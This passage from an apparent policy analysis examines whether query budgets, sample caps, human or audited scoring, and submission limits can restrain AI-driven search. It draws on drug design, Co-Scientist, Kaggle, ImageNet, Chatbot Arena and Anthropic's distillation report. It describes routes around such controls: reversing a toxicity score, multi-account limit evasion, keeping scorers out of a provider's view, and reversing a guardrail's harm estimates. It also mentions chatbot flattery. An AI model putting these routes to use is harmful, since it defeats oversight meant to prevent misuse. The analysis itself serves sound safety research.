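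Both kinds of progress weaken a fixed cap. A limit of 10,000 samples set in 2023 to prevent searches like FunSearch would have been nearly useless for that purpose two years later. *The Little Scientist* (2026), which has the model form and test hypotheses one after another, needed 2,100 calls for a top-ranked result on its own task. It contrasts this with 2 million programs for a single FunSearch result, though the tasks differ.

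Progress has lowered the number of samples needed for any given problem, but people move on to other problems, and the most ambitious searches are now larger than ever. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on it together and wrote about 130 billion tokens, as much text as 65 million candidates of 2,000 tokens each. A cap high enough to leave ordinary research unaffected could still have stopped this search.

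### What one sample can contain

The falling counts also reflect a change in what researchers count as a sample. A FunSearch sample was a function of 10 to 20 lines. For problems where only the final construction mattered, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for constructions themselves. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and may try millions of constructions. It can also start from the best one found so far. The chemist could likewise ask a model for a program that modifies molecules and tests them in her simulator. A cap would count that program as one sample, however many molecules it tested on her computer.

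For example, a program for the circle problem in *EvoAlloc* (2026) starts with five different arrangements of circles and improves each through up to 35,000 small random changes. A single sample can therefore involve up to 175,000 steps before two further rounds of refinement.

Scoring candidates can also use many more queries than proposing them. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design a procedure that solves competition mathematics problems with several calls to a language model. The search ran for 75 generations and tested each design three times on 30 problems, with up to ten calls per problem. At one design per generation, the search used 75 samples but up to 67,500 scoring calls. The coding agent of Chen and colleagues made only 30 rounds of changes on one test of memory over long conversations, but each evaluation covered 100 tasks. A sample cap would hardly affect such searches,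 but a query budget would limit them if the scoring calls go through the provider that enforces it.

One query can involve a lot of work even when the user runs no program. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists work on the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture among the exceptions to the usual procedure.

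Even the strictest cap, one prompt per problem, would have allowed most of these results. But according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the published summaries of the model's reasoning indicate much of this effort went into checking. The model is an agent, unlike the non-agentic designs discussed here, but in either case counting prompts misses the search inside a call.

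The results were also selected across problems. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the model made reportable progress on around 9 percent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has published no data on which problems the model failed on. If the company had been limited to 400 problems chosen at random from the list, it would have had about 37 successes instead of 372. A query budget reduces the output of such a project in direct proportion, while a cap on samples per problem barely reduces it.

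### What the candidates cost

If nobody enforces a cap, the price of computing might still limit a search. The cost of n candidates is

n × (tokens per candidate) × (price per million tokens) / 1,000,000.

At 2,000 tokens per candidate and $1 per million tokens, 1,000 candidates cost $2 and a million cost $2,000.

Prices depend heavily on the model. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that include Navier–Stokes, and that its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in total. If "millions" means at least two million, this gives a rough frontier price of $7 or more per million tokens. A model at one-thirtieth of that price, roughly the gap between the two models in the AlphaEvolve comparison, would cost around $0.25 per million tokens.

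| Price per million tokens | 1,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0.50 | $500 |
| $1 | $2 | $2,000 |
| $7 | $14 | $14,000 |

These figures exclude prompt text, which raises the cost when a loop repeatedly adds earlier programs to the prompt. Even so, 1,000 candidates cost less than a restaurant meal, and any laboratory with an equipment budget can afford a million.

Reported costs of complete searches are similarly low. *The Little Scientist* reports that the FunSearch result that took 2 million programs cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing, or less than a tenth of a cent per program. Georgiev and colleagues beat a published bound with the cheapest model for a few dollars. LEVI spent $4.50 on each of six tasks and $12.50 on a seventh, while the published runs of competing systems had budgets of $15 to $30. LEVI had the best score on six of the seven. In August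 2026 OpenAI solved ten open problems with an early version of its next model. The company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates for its Sol model, or about $200 per problem.

Cost was already a weak limit on repeated sampling in 2024. Brown and colleagues paid $0.0072 for each attempt by the DeepSeek model to fix a software bug, so 250 attempts at one bug cost $1.80. Five attempts per bug with this model fixed more bugs than one attempt per bug with either of two leading models, at less than a third of the cost.

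Prices will probably keep falling. If the cost of a fixed workload drops fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the million candidates that cost $14,000 today will cost about $875 in two years. Better search methods reduce the cost further because they need fewer candidates.

A sample cap and a tight budget favor different models. In the AlphaEvolve comparison, the cheaper model needed twice as many calls at a fifteenth to a thirtieth of the price, so a complete search cost about 7 to 13 percent as much. A user short of money would choose that model and draw more samples. Under a sample cap, the same user would have reason to pay for the strongest model available.

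### When evaluation is the expensive part

All of these searches had an evaluator that was cheap to run. Many scientific questions have no such evaluator, so the cost of testing candidates can limit a search even when no rule caps the number of samples.

Running time alone can limit how many samples a search system uses. FunSearch needed evaluations that took no more than about 20 minutes on one processor. At 20 minutes each, a million programs would have kept 150 evaluators busy for three months. AlphaEvolve can handle evaluations that last hours because it needs far fewer of them.

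Laboratory work costs much more. Suppose synthesizing and testing one catalyst costs the chemist $500, and her laboratory can test ten a day. Generating 1,000 candidates would cost $2 at $1 per million tokens, but testing them would cost $500,000 and take 100 days. A cap of 1,000 would be redundant, because she would run out of money or patience long before she reached it.

Mathematics has a similar bottleneck when no computer can check a proof. Many of the October papers are more than 100 pages long, and mathematicians will probably need years to work out exactly what they contain. OpenAI included machine-checkable proofs for many results, which removes most of the work of finding errors in those. The three manuscripts it withdrew all lacked such proofs.

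Sometimes a test changes the thing it acts on, which makes repeated attempts difficult. Bhandari and colleagues point out that keeping the best of several complete attempts requires a separate copy of the environment for each one. An agent working on somebody's own computer has only one environment, so it can't try eight ways of reorganizing the files and keep the best one.

When evaluation is expensive, people have a strong reason to find a cheaper substitute, and several recent systems are built to do so. *EvoAlloc* chooses which candidates to evaluate fully and discards the rest. For tasks where testing is the main expense, LEVI picks a small set of test cases that ranks candidates in nearly the same order as the full set. In Tanveer's experiments on improving prompts, this reduced the average number of test runs to 2,191, compared with 4,985 for a competing method, and the average score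 was slightly higher. Tanveer acknowledges that LEVI's use of cheaper models can require more evaluations overall, which is a disadvantage when each one takes hours.

A substitute for the full test, like the chemist's simulator, is another proxy score. If she generates a million candidates, ranks them by simulator and sends only the top 20 to the laboratory, the cost of real tests no longer limits how hard she selects on the simulator's mistakes. The laboratory tests still limit the damage, because if the 20 don't work, she will find out before she builds a factory around one of them. If she skips the laboratory and trusts the simulator, she loses that protection, and her only remaining cost is a few cents or dollars per additional thousand candidates.

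## Case reports: generators joined to automated scorers

A rule that only people may score candidates would bring back the work that a cheap simulator removes. The chemist could still generate a million catalysts for a few thousand dollars, but a person would have to score each one. At one candidate a minute, eight hours a day, that would take one person more than eight years of working days. Two reported cases help in judging this rule: a drug-design program that its owners turned toward poisons, and a Google system that ranks research ideas.

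### A reversed toxicity score

The organizers of a Swiss arms control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, to discuss how people could misuse AI in drug discovery. The company's researchers had never thought about such misuse. Their software proposed molecules and scored them, and the score normally penalized predicted toxicity. To prepare their talk, they reversed that part of the score to reward predicted toxicity.

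King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that within hours the software generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Some were already known as chemical weapons. A review of cancer drug research, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, puts the time at under six hours, or nearly two molecules a second. The review points out that because nobody made any of the molecules, the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a system, not that any particular new molecule is as toxic as predicted.

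A person spending one minute on each molecule would need 83 working days to judge 40,000 of them, and would learn little about a molecule's toxicity from a minute's look at its structure. A ban on automated scorers would have made the exercise impractical for any company that obeyed it. But it would also have stopped the company's ordinary work, which uses the same score to keep toxic molecules out of medicines. The company ran everything on its own system, so no outsider would have noticed a violation.

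The researchers suggested, instead of such a ban, that developers offer published models through a public interface, which keeps the model on the owner's servers, and release code and data only on request. They also proposed a hotline for reporting anyone who develops toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. Hendrix's *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* lists a further proposal, an industry code of conduct under which companies would train employees and prevent unauthorized access. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the team later briefed the White House science office.

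A public interface lets the owner log requests and refuse some of them. It gives the owner control over scoring only if the score is also calculated on the owner's servers, and it does not restrict people who already have their own generator. The researchers also warned that companies offering to synthesize molecules face few checks. A check at synthesis would work regardless of how the buyer found the molecule or who scored it.

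### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist, formerly called AI co-scientist, uses automated scoring for ideas that can't be tested just by running a program. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents built on Google's Gemini language model, each with different instructions.

1. A scientist writes a research goal in plain language, and the system derives criteria from it, such as novelty and feasibility.
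2. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
3. A reflection agent reviews them, as a journal's referee would, and filters out flawed ones.
4. A ranking agent gives each new hypothesis a rating of 1200 and matches it against others. For the top-ranked ones, the model simulates a scientific debate before it picks a winner.
5. An evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the leaders, and these enter the tournament too.
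6. A meta-review agent summarizes recurring reasons for winning and losing, and the software adds this summary to the other agents' instructions.

The ratings follow the Elo system used in chess, in which a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 76 percent of matches. This search is adaptive, like the evolutionary search for computer code, but its scores come from a language model's judgment.

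Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) states that the system can explore thousands of research directions and spends most of its computation on verifying hypotheses. A ban on automated scoring would therefore remove most of the system's computation. People could hardly replace the automated judge in the tournament that ranks hypotheses, since comparing every pair among 100 hypotheses takes 4,950 matches, or more than ten working days at a minute each. Other groups have also adopted tournaments. *EvoScientist* (2026) uses an Elo tournament because it can give a stable ranking even when individual judgments are noisy.

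Gottweis and colleagues measured how hypothesis ratings changed with more computation across 203 research goals. They divided each run into ten equal parts and found that both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose from the earliest hypotheses to the latest. On 15 difficult goals set by biomedical experts, they saw no sign of the ratings leveling off. However, the ratings come from the system's own judge, and Gottweis and colleagues caution that they are not based on independent ground truth. The ratings could rise because the hypotheses are improving or merely because they are getting better at winning debates.

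Other tests suggest that some of the improvement is real. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, refinement by the evolution agent raised precision from 70.9 to 75.4 percent. In a blind comparison on 11 research goals, experts preferred Co-Scientist to three ordinary language models, but its average rank of 2.36 out of 4 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if all four systems were equally good.

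The automated reviewer was also weak. Given one right and one wrong GPQA answer, it would rate the right one higher only about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These tests used Gemini 2.0 models, and newer models may be more accurate.

Nature published the research in May 2026. Google DeepMind then announced a gradual release to individual researchers through a tool called Hypothesis Generation. Meanwhile, companies and US national laboratories tried a version for organizations, which Google's *Gemini for Science* describes as still in preview. After testing for misuse in areas such as chemical and biological weapons, the developers added classifiers that flag unethical research goals.

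### What human scoring achieves

The Co-Scientist team and the makers of a similar system called Robin both emphasize that a scientist would always be in the loop, according to Nature Asia. Having a scientist in the loop is a much weaker condition than having people do the scoring. In a study of existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, oncologists saw only the 30 candidates that the tournament had ranked highest. Gottweis and colleagues report that the final review took roughly three hours, or about six minutes per candidate if the time was split evenly.

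The delay caused by a people-only rule would depend on the size of the search. Co-Scientist chose from a list of 2,300 approved drugs and considered 34 types of cancer. One person could look at 2,300 drugs for a single cancer in just under five working days, which a hospital might accept. All 78,200 combinations of drug and cancer would take that person 163 working days.

In return, the rule limits the number of candidates and has a person look at each one. If the candidates are independent draws, a day's work by one reviewer can make any output at most 480 times as likely as before. The reviewer may also notice what the score leaves out. For example, a chemist whose simulator calculates only speed might see that a proposed catalyst contains a scarce metal or would give off a toxic gas.

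Human review is a looser limit than it looks, because it slows an adaptive search but the reviewers' choices still steer it. Ten reviewers can judge 4,800 candidates a day, or 480 each. If one reviewer picks the best of ten and the program bases the next ten on that choice, that reviewer can complete 48 rounds in a day, and the worst-case factor becomes 10⁴⁸.

The chemist can get most of the benefit of human review with much less work. Suppose she lets the simulator rank 1,000 candidates, one in 500 of which has a falsely high score, then inspects them from the top down and keeps the first one that looks sound. If she misses one error in ten, her chance of ending up with a simulator error falls from 86 to 18 percent, and on average she inspects fewer than three candidates. Cutting the number of samples from 1,000 to 100 without inspecting any would reduce the risk by the same amount. With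 10,000 samples, however, the risk is 86 percent even with her inspection, so she still needs to cap the number of samples.

### Human approval as a proxy

The leukemia experts chose five drugs for laboratory tests, and three of them inhibited the cancer cells. They then chose three from a list of drugs with no earlier evidence of working against this cancer, and one of those worked. In a separate study, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's top-ranked ideas for treating liver fibrosis (scarring).

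PC-Tablet's *Google DeepMind Introduces Co-Scientist AI Assistant to Speed Up Scientific Discovery* compares the fibrosis results with those for two drugs that Gary Peltz, a Stanford professor, picked by reading the literature himself.

| Source of the candidates | Disease | Drugs tested | Worked in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist and experts | Leukemia | 5 | 3 |
| Co-Scientist and experts, no earlier evidence | Leukemia | 3 | 1 |
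| Co-Scientist and experts | Liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 |
| Peltz's own reading | Liver fibrosis | 2 | 0 |

The fibrosis comparison is weak evidence that relying on human judgment alone can miss good candidates, but it is far too small to establish this. If two of the five drugs would have worked regardless of who picked them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30 percent of the time.

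Across the first three rows, drugs that had passed both the tournament and expert review worked in 6 of 11 cases. A laboratory test is also a proxy, because a drug that kills cells in a dish may do little for a patient. One of the successful leukemia drugs had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with heavily treated patients, and Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) accordingly treats such results as evidence only that the system generated candidates that did well in laboratory tests, with experts guiding the process.

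People also respond to how an idea is presented. Bengio and colleagues object to training AI on human feedback because it rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluators, citing flattery by chatbots as one thing that can go wrong. A reviewer who reads 480 explanations and keeps the most convincing one applies a similar pressure without any training, and is the person least likely to notice if that explanation is wrong.

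A strict rule that only people may check proposals would be a particular problem for the Scientist AI, whose generator is allowed to produce misleading proposals because the predictor checks them. The rule would forbid that check and leave people to evaluate the generator's most persuasive mistakes without help.

### Scorers outside the provider's view

Because the chemist's simulator runs on her own computer, a provider could do little more than ban automated scorers in its terms of use. Careful customers would obey the ban, but the provider couldn't tell whether a person or a program had chosen the winner.

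The provider can see more when the scorer is a hosted model. Google runs Co-Scientist's tournaments on its own computers, so it can count the matches, screen the research goals and stop a run. Someone who builds a similar tournament on another company's model has to ask that model thousands of times which of two hypotheses is better, and the company can easily recognize this pattern. Building such a tournament is not difficult, because Gottweis and colleagues published the agents' prompts and an outline of the program, and they say the design works with other models. But a user who wants to keep the scoring private can run the scorer on a personal computer and use the hosted model only to generate ideas.

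### The predictor as its own scorer

A user with a predictor doesn't need separate scoring software. The user can ask the predictor how likely each of a thousand plans is to succeed, then sort the plans by probability. A ban on automated scorers would have to forbid either the predictor's basic function or comparing two of its answers.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed questions of this kind long before the Scientist AI. It studied AI systems that can only answer questions. One of its designs can report the most likely value of an unknown quantity and the probability of that value. Another picks from a list the research project most likely to succeed, and people may judge success by entirely subjective standards. The paper assumed a system that seeks rewards, unlike LawZero's predictor, but anyone could ask a predictor the same questions. With a list of 1,000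 projects, a single answer would replace a whole tournament, and a query counter would record one question.

An ideal predictor would be an unusually good scorer because selecting the highest-rated plan would not inflate that plan's score, whereas it does with a noisy simulator. If the predictor's starting assumptions were sound and its scores were exact probabilities given the information it had, a plan rated at 90 percent would still have a 90 percent chance of success after being selected as the highest rated of 1,000.

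Real predictors only approximate this. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is worthless but is rated 99 percent, and no good plan is rated as high. A person who looks up the ratings of 480 plans by hand and keeps the highest has about a 5 percent chance of choosing a worthless one. A program that does the same with 100,000 plans is almost certain to choose one. Bengio and colleagues argue that such unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare as the predictor gets more computing power. That helps someone who asks an ordinary question, but a search for the highest rating selects for the rare exceptions. Their safety argument also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

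Even exact probabilities would cover only the question asked. If a chemist asks whether a catalyst will double the reaction rate, the top-rated candidate may still be poisonous. She can add a question about toxicity, but she also has to think of every other harm.

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose relies on the predictor's estimates of how likely an action is to cause harm. Anyone who could read those estimates could reverse the ranking, much as the toxicity score was reversed, and look for the most harmful action. The guardrail does not release the estimates, but this protects against misuse only while the user has no direct access to the predictor.

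### Audited criteria instead of human scorers

LawZero's rule for selection allows automated scoring but restricts the scoring criteria. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold, the software around the predictor, to use explicit, audited criteria when it decides whether to release an answer or chooses among several. Acceptable criteria include accuracy on fixed data, results on a fixed set of tests, and the predictor's own estimates of harm. For example, some predictions come true because people hear them, so several answers could each prove correct once released. The scaffold may then choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. They say this requirement is sufficient for their analysis and leave a full set of conditions for acceptable scaffolds to future work.

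This rule fits the drug-design case better than a ban on automated scorers does. An auditor who read the scoring code would approve a scorer that penalizes toxicity and reject one that rewards it, so the company could continue its normal work.

Co-Scientist would be harder to audit. Its criteria are written in plain language, but a language model applies them, and its summaries of earlier debates change the agents' instructions during a run. Gottweis and colleagues tested the reflection agent on published ideas, which should all have scored low for novelty. The agent gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. An auditor would not have found this error by reading the criterion, so an audit has to include cases with known answers.

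An approved criterion can still fail under strong selection, because the requirement doesn't limit how many candidates the scaffold may rank. The requirement also covers only selection by the scaffold, so a customer who copies the predictor's answers into a spreadsheet and sorts them is using a criterion that nobody has audited.

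## Field evidence: submission limits in machine-learning competitions

For more than a decade, machine-learning competitions have limited how often entrants can have their predictions scored, which makes them the closest thing to a real trial of a query budget. The organizers publish test questions, such as photographs to classify, and keep the answers secret. Entrants submit predictions and receive a score.

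### How organizers ration the scorer

An entrant who keeps adjusting a model to raise its score on a test set will eventually overfit to the quirks of that set, like an analyst who keeps reusing one dataset.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the defenses at Kaggle, a large competition platform. Kaggle limits how often entrants may submit and, to some extent, how many digits of the score they see. It also splits the test set in two. Scores on the first part appear on a public leaderboard during the competition. Scores on the second part decide the final ranking and stay hidden until the end, so entrants can't optimize against them.

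The hidden score is a fair check only if each entrant has few chances at it. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes a design in which entrants select a set number of submissions to count. DrivenData, another platform, automatically uses each entrant's best submission. An entrant complained on DrivenData's forum that this resembled a lottery in which the person with the most tickets wins, and an organizer replied that the submission limit prevents that.

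A limit per entrant also requires rules about who counts as one entrant. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* disqualifies people who submit from multiple accounts. Under the rules of a Kaggle competition posted on HeroX, two teams may merge only if their combined submissions don't exceed the daily limit multiplied by the number of days the competition has run. Without this condition, two teams could search separately and then pool what they had learned.

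The limit prevents a simple attack that raises an entrant's score without improving her predictions on new questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and an entrant knows nothing about the subject. She submits many sets of random answers, reverses every set that scores below 50 percent, and takes a majority vote of all the sets. After 100 submissions her vote scores about 53 percent, and after 1,000 it scores about 60 percent, although she would still get only 50 percent on new questions. Keeping only the best of 1,000 random sets would give her 51.6 percent. At two submissions a week, making 1,000 submissions would take almost ten years.

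Blum and Hardt tested a deliberate attack on a Kaggle-style leaderboard and found that the leaderboard's accuracy fell rapidly as submissions increased. Their alternative, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. It needs no limit on submissions because most of them give the entrant almost no information. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

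Some entrants tune their submissions to the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on the Higgs boson with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth on the hidden data.

### The 2015 ImageNet case

The best-known violation of a submission limit occurred in the ImageNet challenge, a contest to recognize objects in photographs. Its test server carried the notice "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week." On May 19, 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got around this limit by creating multiple accounts.

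In a fuller notice on June 2, ImageNet named the Chinese technology company Baidu. Between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 in five days in March. An entrant who obeyed the limit could have made about 48 in that period. The organizers noticed the irregularities on May 14 and published charts of the server's activity that separated the accounts they had linked to the team from all others.

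The organizers declared that the Baidu team's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked the team not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months, because any new Baidu entry might build on what the extra submissions had revealed.

The team's leader, Ren Wu, at first apologized for a "mistake". According to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), Baidu then investigated, concluded that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed that leader. Wu denied cheating and argued that "you" in the rule meant each person, so the team paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions. He admitted that the team had twice exceeded even the ten a week that this reading allowed. It also doesn't explain why five authors would need 30 accounts.

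The extra submissions could have affected the ranking. AIwire reports a final error rate of 4.58 percent for Baidu, against 4.8 percent for Google, and a test set of 100,000 images. With that many images, chance shifts a measured error rate by about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good, independent models would therefore look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is most of Baidu's lead. The real effect was probably smaller, because similar models make similar mistakes, and luck can't explain most of Baidu's improvement from its earlier 5.98 percent. But the organizers were right that picking the best of many near-identical entries can yield a "small but potentially significant advantage".

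### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model on an Elo-like scale. Its operator, LMArena (now Arena), lets developers test unreleased models under code names.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these contests and argued that private testing distorts the ranking. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. These counts are approximate because they identified the makers by asking the anonymous models who built them. A developer could see every variant's score and publish only the best, which is a form of best-of-n selection scored by the public.

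Singh and colleagues estimated the gain in a simulation. They report about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten. A 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of contests. They also ran a small test on the site, in which two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

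LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It adds that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than their margins of error. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixed two effects. A developer who tests many variants may find one that is better, which is what a benchmark is for, or one that scored higher by luck.

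Much of the disagreement stems from this distinction. The margins of error in the test of identical copies were about ±21 points. If those are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes per model the margins are narrower, so LMArena's figure for the gain from luck is plausible. Any larger gain must come from real differences between the variants.

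Those differences may still reflect the voters' tastes more than general quality, and new votes can't correct for that because they come from people with the same tastes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about the live site. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

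Singh and colleagues proposed a ban on withdrawing scores and a strict public cap on private variants per developer, for example three at a time. They wanted the cap to apply to the whole company, because outsiders can't check which variants belong to which model.

LMArena did not adopt a numerical cap. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. If a developer tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows multiple private variants and lets developers withdraw them. Scores that include votes from before a model's release now count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. For models listed before their public release, the developer must also confirm in writing that the released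 model will be identical to the tested one.

Arena therefore chose to score the winner again instead of limiting the number of candidates. Rescoring takes little extra work and removes the luck from the winner's score, but developers can still search for whatever voters like.

### Why reused tests have held up

Repeated queries have been less damaging in machine-learning competitions than the worst-case theory allows. Damage at that level would have left years of rankings nearly worthless. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and hidden scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

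The table covers the four most popular competitions scored by accuracy. The fourth column gives √(k/n), the worst-case formula for adaptive queries, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public test examples. This estimate ignores constant factors and treats all entrants as one person who sees every score, so it overstates the danger of overfitting. The last column describes the top tenth of submissions.

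| Competition | Submissions | Public test examples | Worst-case error | Gap between public and hidden accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 38 points | Very small |
| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 64 points | About 1 point |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | No limit | About 1 point, with hidden scores higher |
| Product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 11 points | Very small |

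In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was within two points of zero, and it was negative as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had a very small test set or a public part that differed systematically from the hidden part. One public test set had only 90 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. A finer statistical test found signs of mild overfitting, mostly among the top submissions.

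"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" concludes that its results cast doubt on whether limiting the reuse of test data makes machine learning more reliable. But the Kaggle competitions it studied limited submissions, so finding little overfitting in them doesn't show what would happen without a limit.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues provide better evidence on that point in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They modeled the new ImageNet set on the validation set, which researchers can use as often as they like, rather than on the test set behind the restricted server.

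Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. But the models ranked in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If the gains had come only from fitting the old test, later models should have gained less on the new one. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images, because it disappeared on a version with easier images. They can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount.

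Researchers have proposed several reasons why the damage stayed so small.

- Models resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, against 62 percent if their mistakes were independent. Testing a near-copy gives luck little new opportunity.
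- People ignore most scores. If an entrant responds only to the few that beat her previous best, she takes in little feedback, as with the rare "yes" answers in SparseValidate. Recht and colleagues note that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to.
- Ordinary training restricts the choice. A model has to do well on its training data before anyone bothers to submit it, which rules out the random guesses used in the attack.

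Kaggle's entrants also had a reason to restrain themselves, since the hidden score decided who won.

### What carries over to a non-agentic AI

Some of this is reassuring for someone running an outer loop around a non-agentic AI. Candidates from a single model also tend to resemble each other, so picking the best of 1,000 may exploit a scorer's random errors less than it would if the candidates were independent. The protection is weaker if a program uses every score to choose the next query, as the attacker does and most competitors don't.

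The competition results also concern a mild kind of error. A large test set is a random sample of what the organizers want to measure, so its errors are small and a second sample won't repeat them. The catalyst simulator that fails on one candidate in 500, however, would fail on the same candidate again. A hidden score from the same simulator would confirm the false winner, so the chemist needs a final check with different faults, such as a laboratory test. Similarly, no submission limit would have prevented the 11-point drop on ImageNet, which came far more from a small change in how people chose the images than from years of reuse.

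Enforcement is harder to transfer from competitions to other uses of AI models. Competition organizers own the scorer, usually know who the entrants are and can disqualify them. Even so, the Baidu team exceeded its limit for more than five months before anyone acted. The sanction worked because the team wanted an official result under its own name. A chemist who finds a good catalyst can use it without the approval of the company that sold her the model, so disqualification wouldn't stop her. Organizers can also correct a ranking after the fact, but nobody can take back a toxin recipe once a user has it.

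Submission limits also restrict a different part of the search than a provider's sample cap does. Competition organizers count only queries to the scorer, so entrants can train as many models as they like. A model provider can limit samples but usually not scoring, because the customer usually owns the scorer. The competition record therefore supports the use of query budgets by whoever controls the scoring, but it provides little evidence about whether a provider's sample cap would work.

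A laboratory that runs its own searches is in the same position as a competition organizer. It can let its chemists query the simulator freely, but keep a second test separate from the search and let each project submit only a few finalists to it. If a project keeps revising its candidates after seeing those results, the second test gradually becomes part of the search, and the laboratory needs a new one.

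## Field evidence: rate limits, account checks and usage logs at AI providers

Unlike a competition organizer, a company that sells access to a model over the internet often runs only the generator and may know little about its customers. The largest test of such a company's limits has come from rivals trying to copy its models.

### The campaigns reported in February 2026

The copying is done by distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading providers forbid outsiders to do it (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). Copying at this level takes many answers, so an effective limit on queries should make it difficult.

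Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of distillation attacks. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
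| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its ban on copying. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, the technical data attached to each request, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

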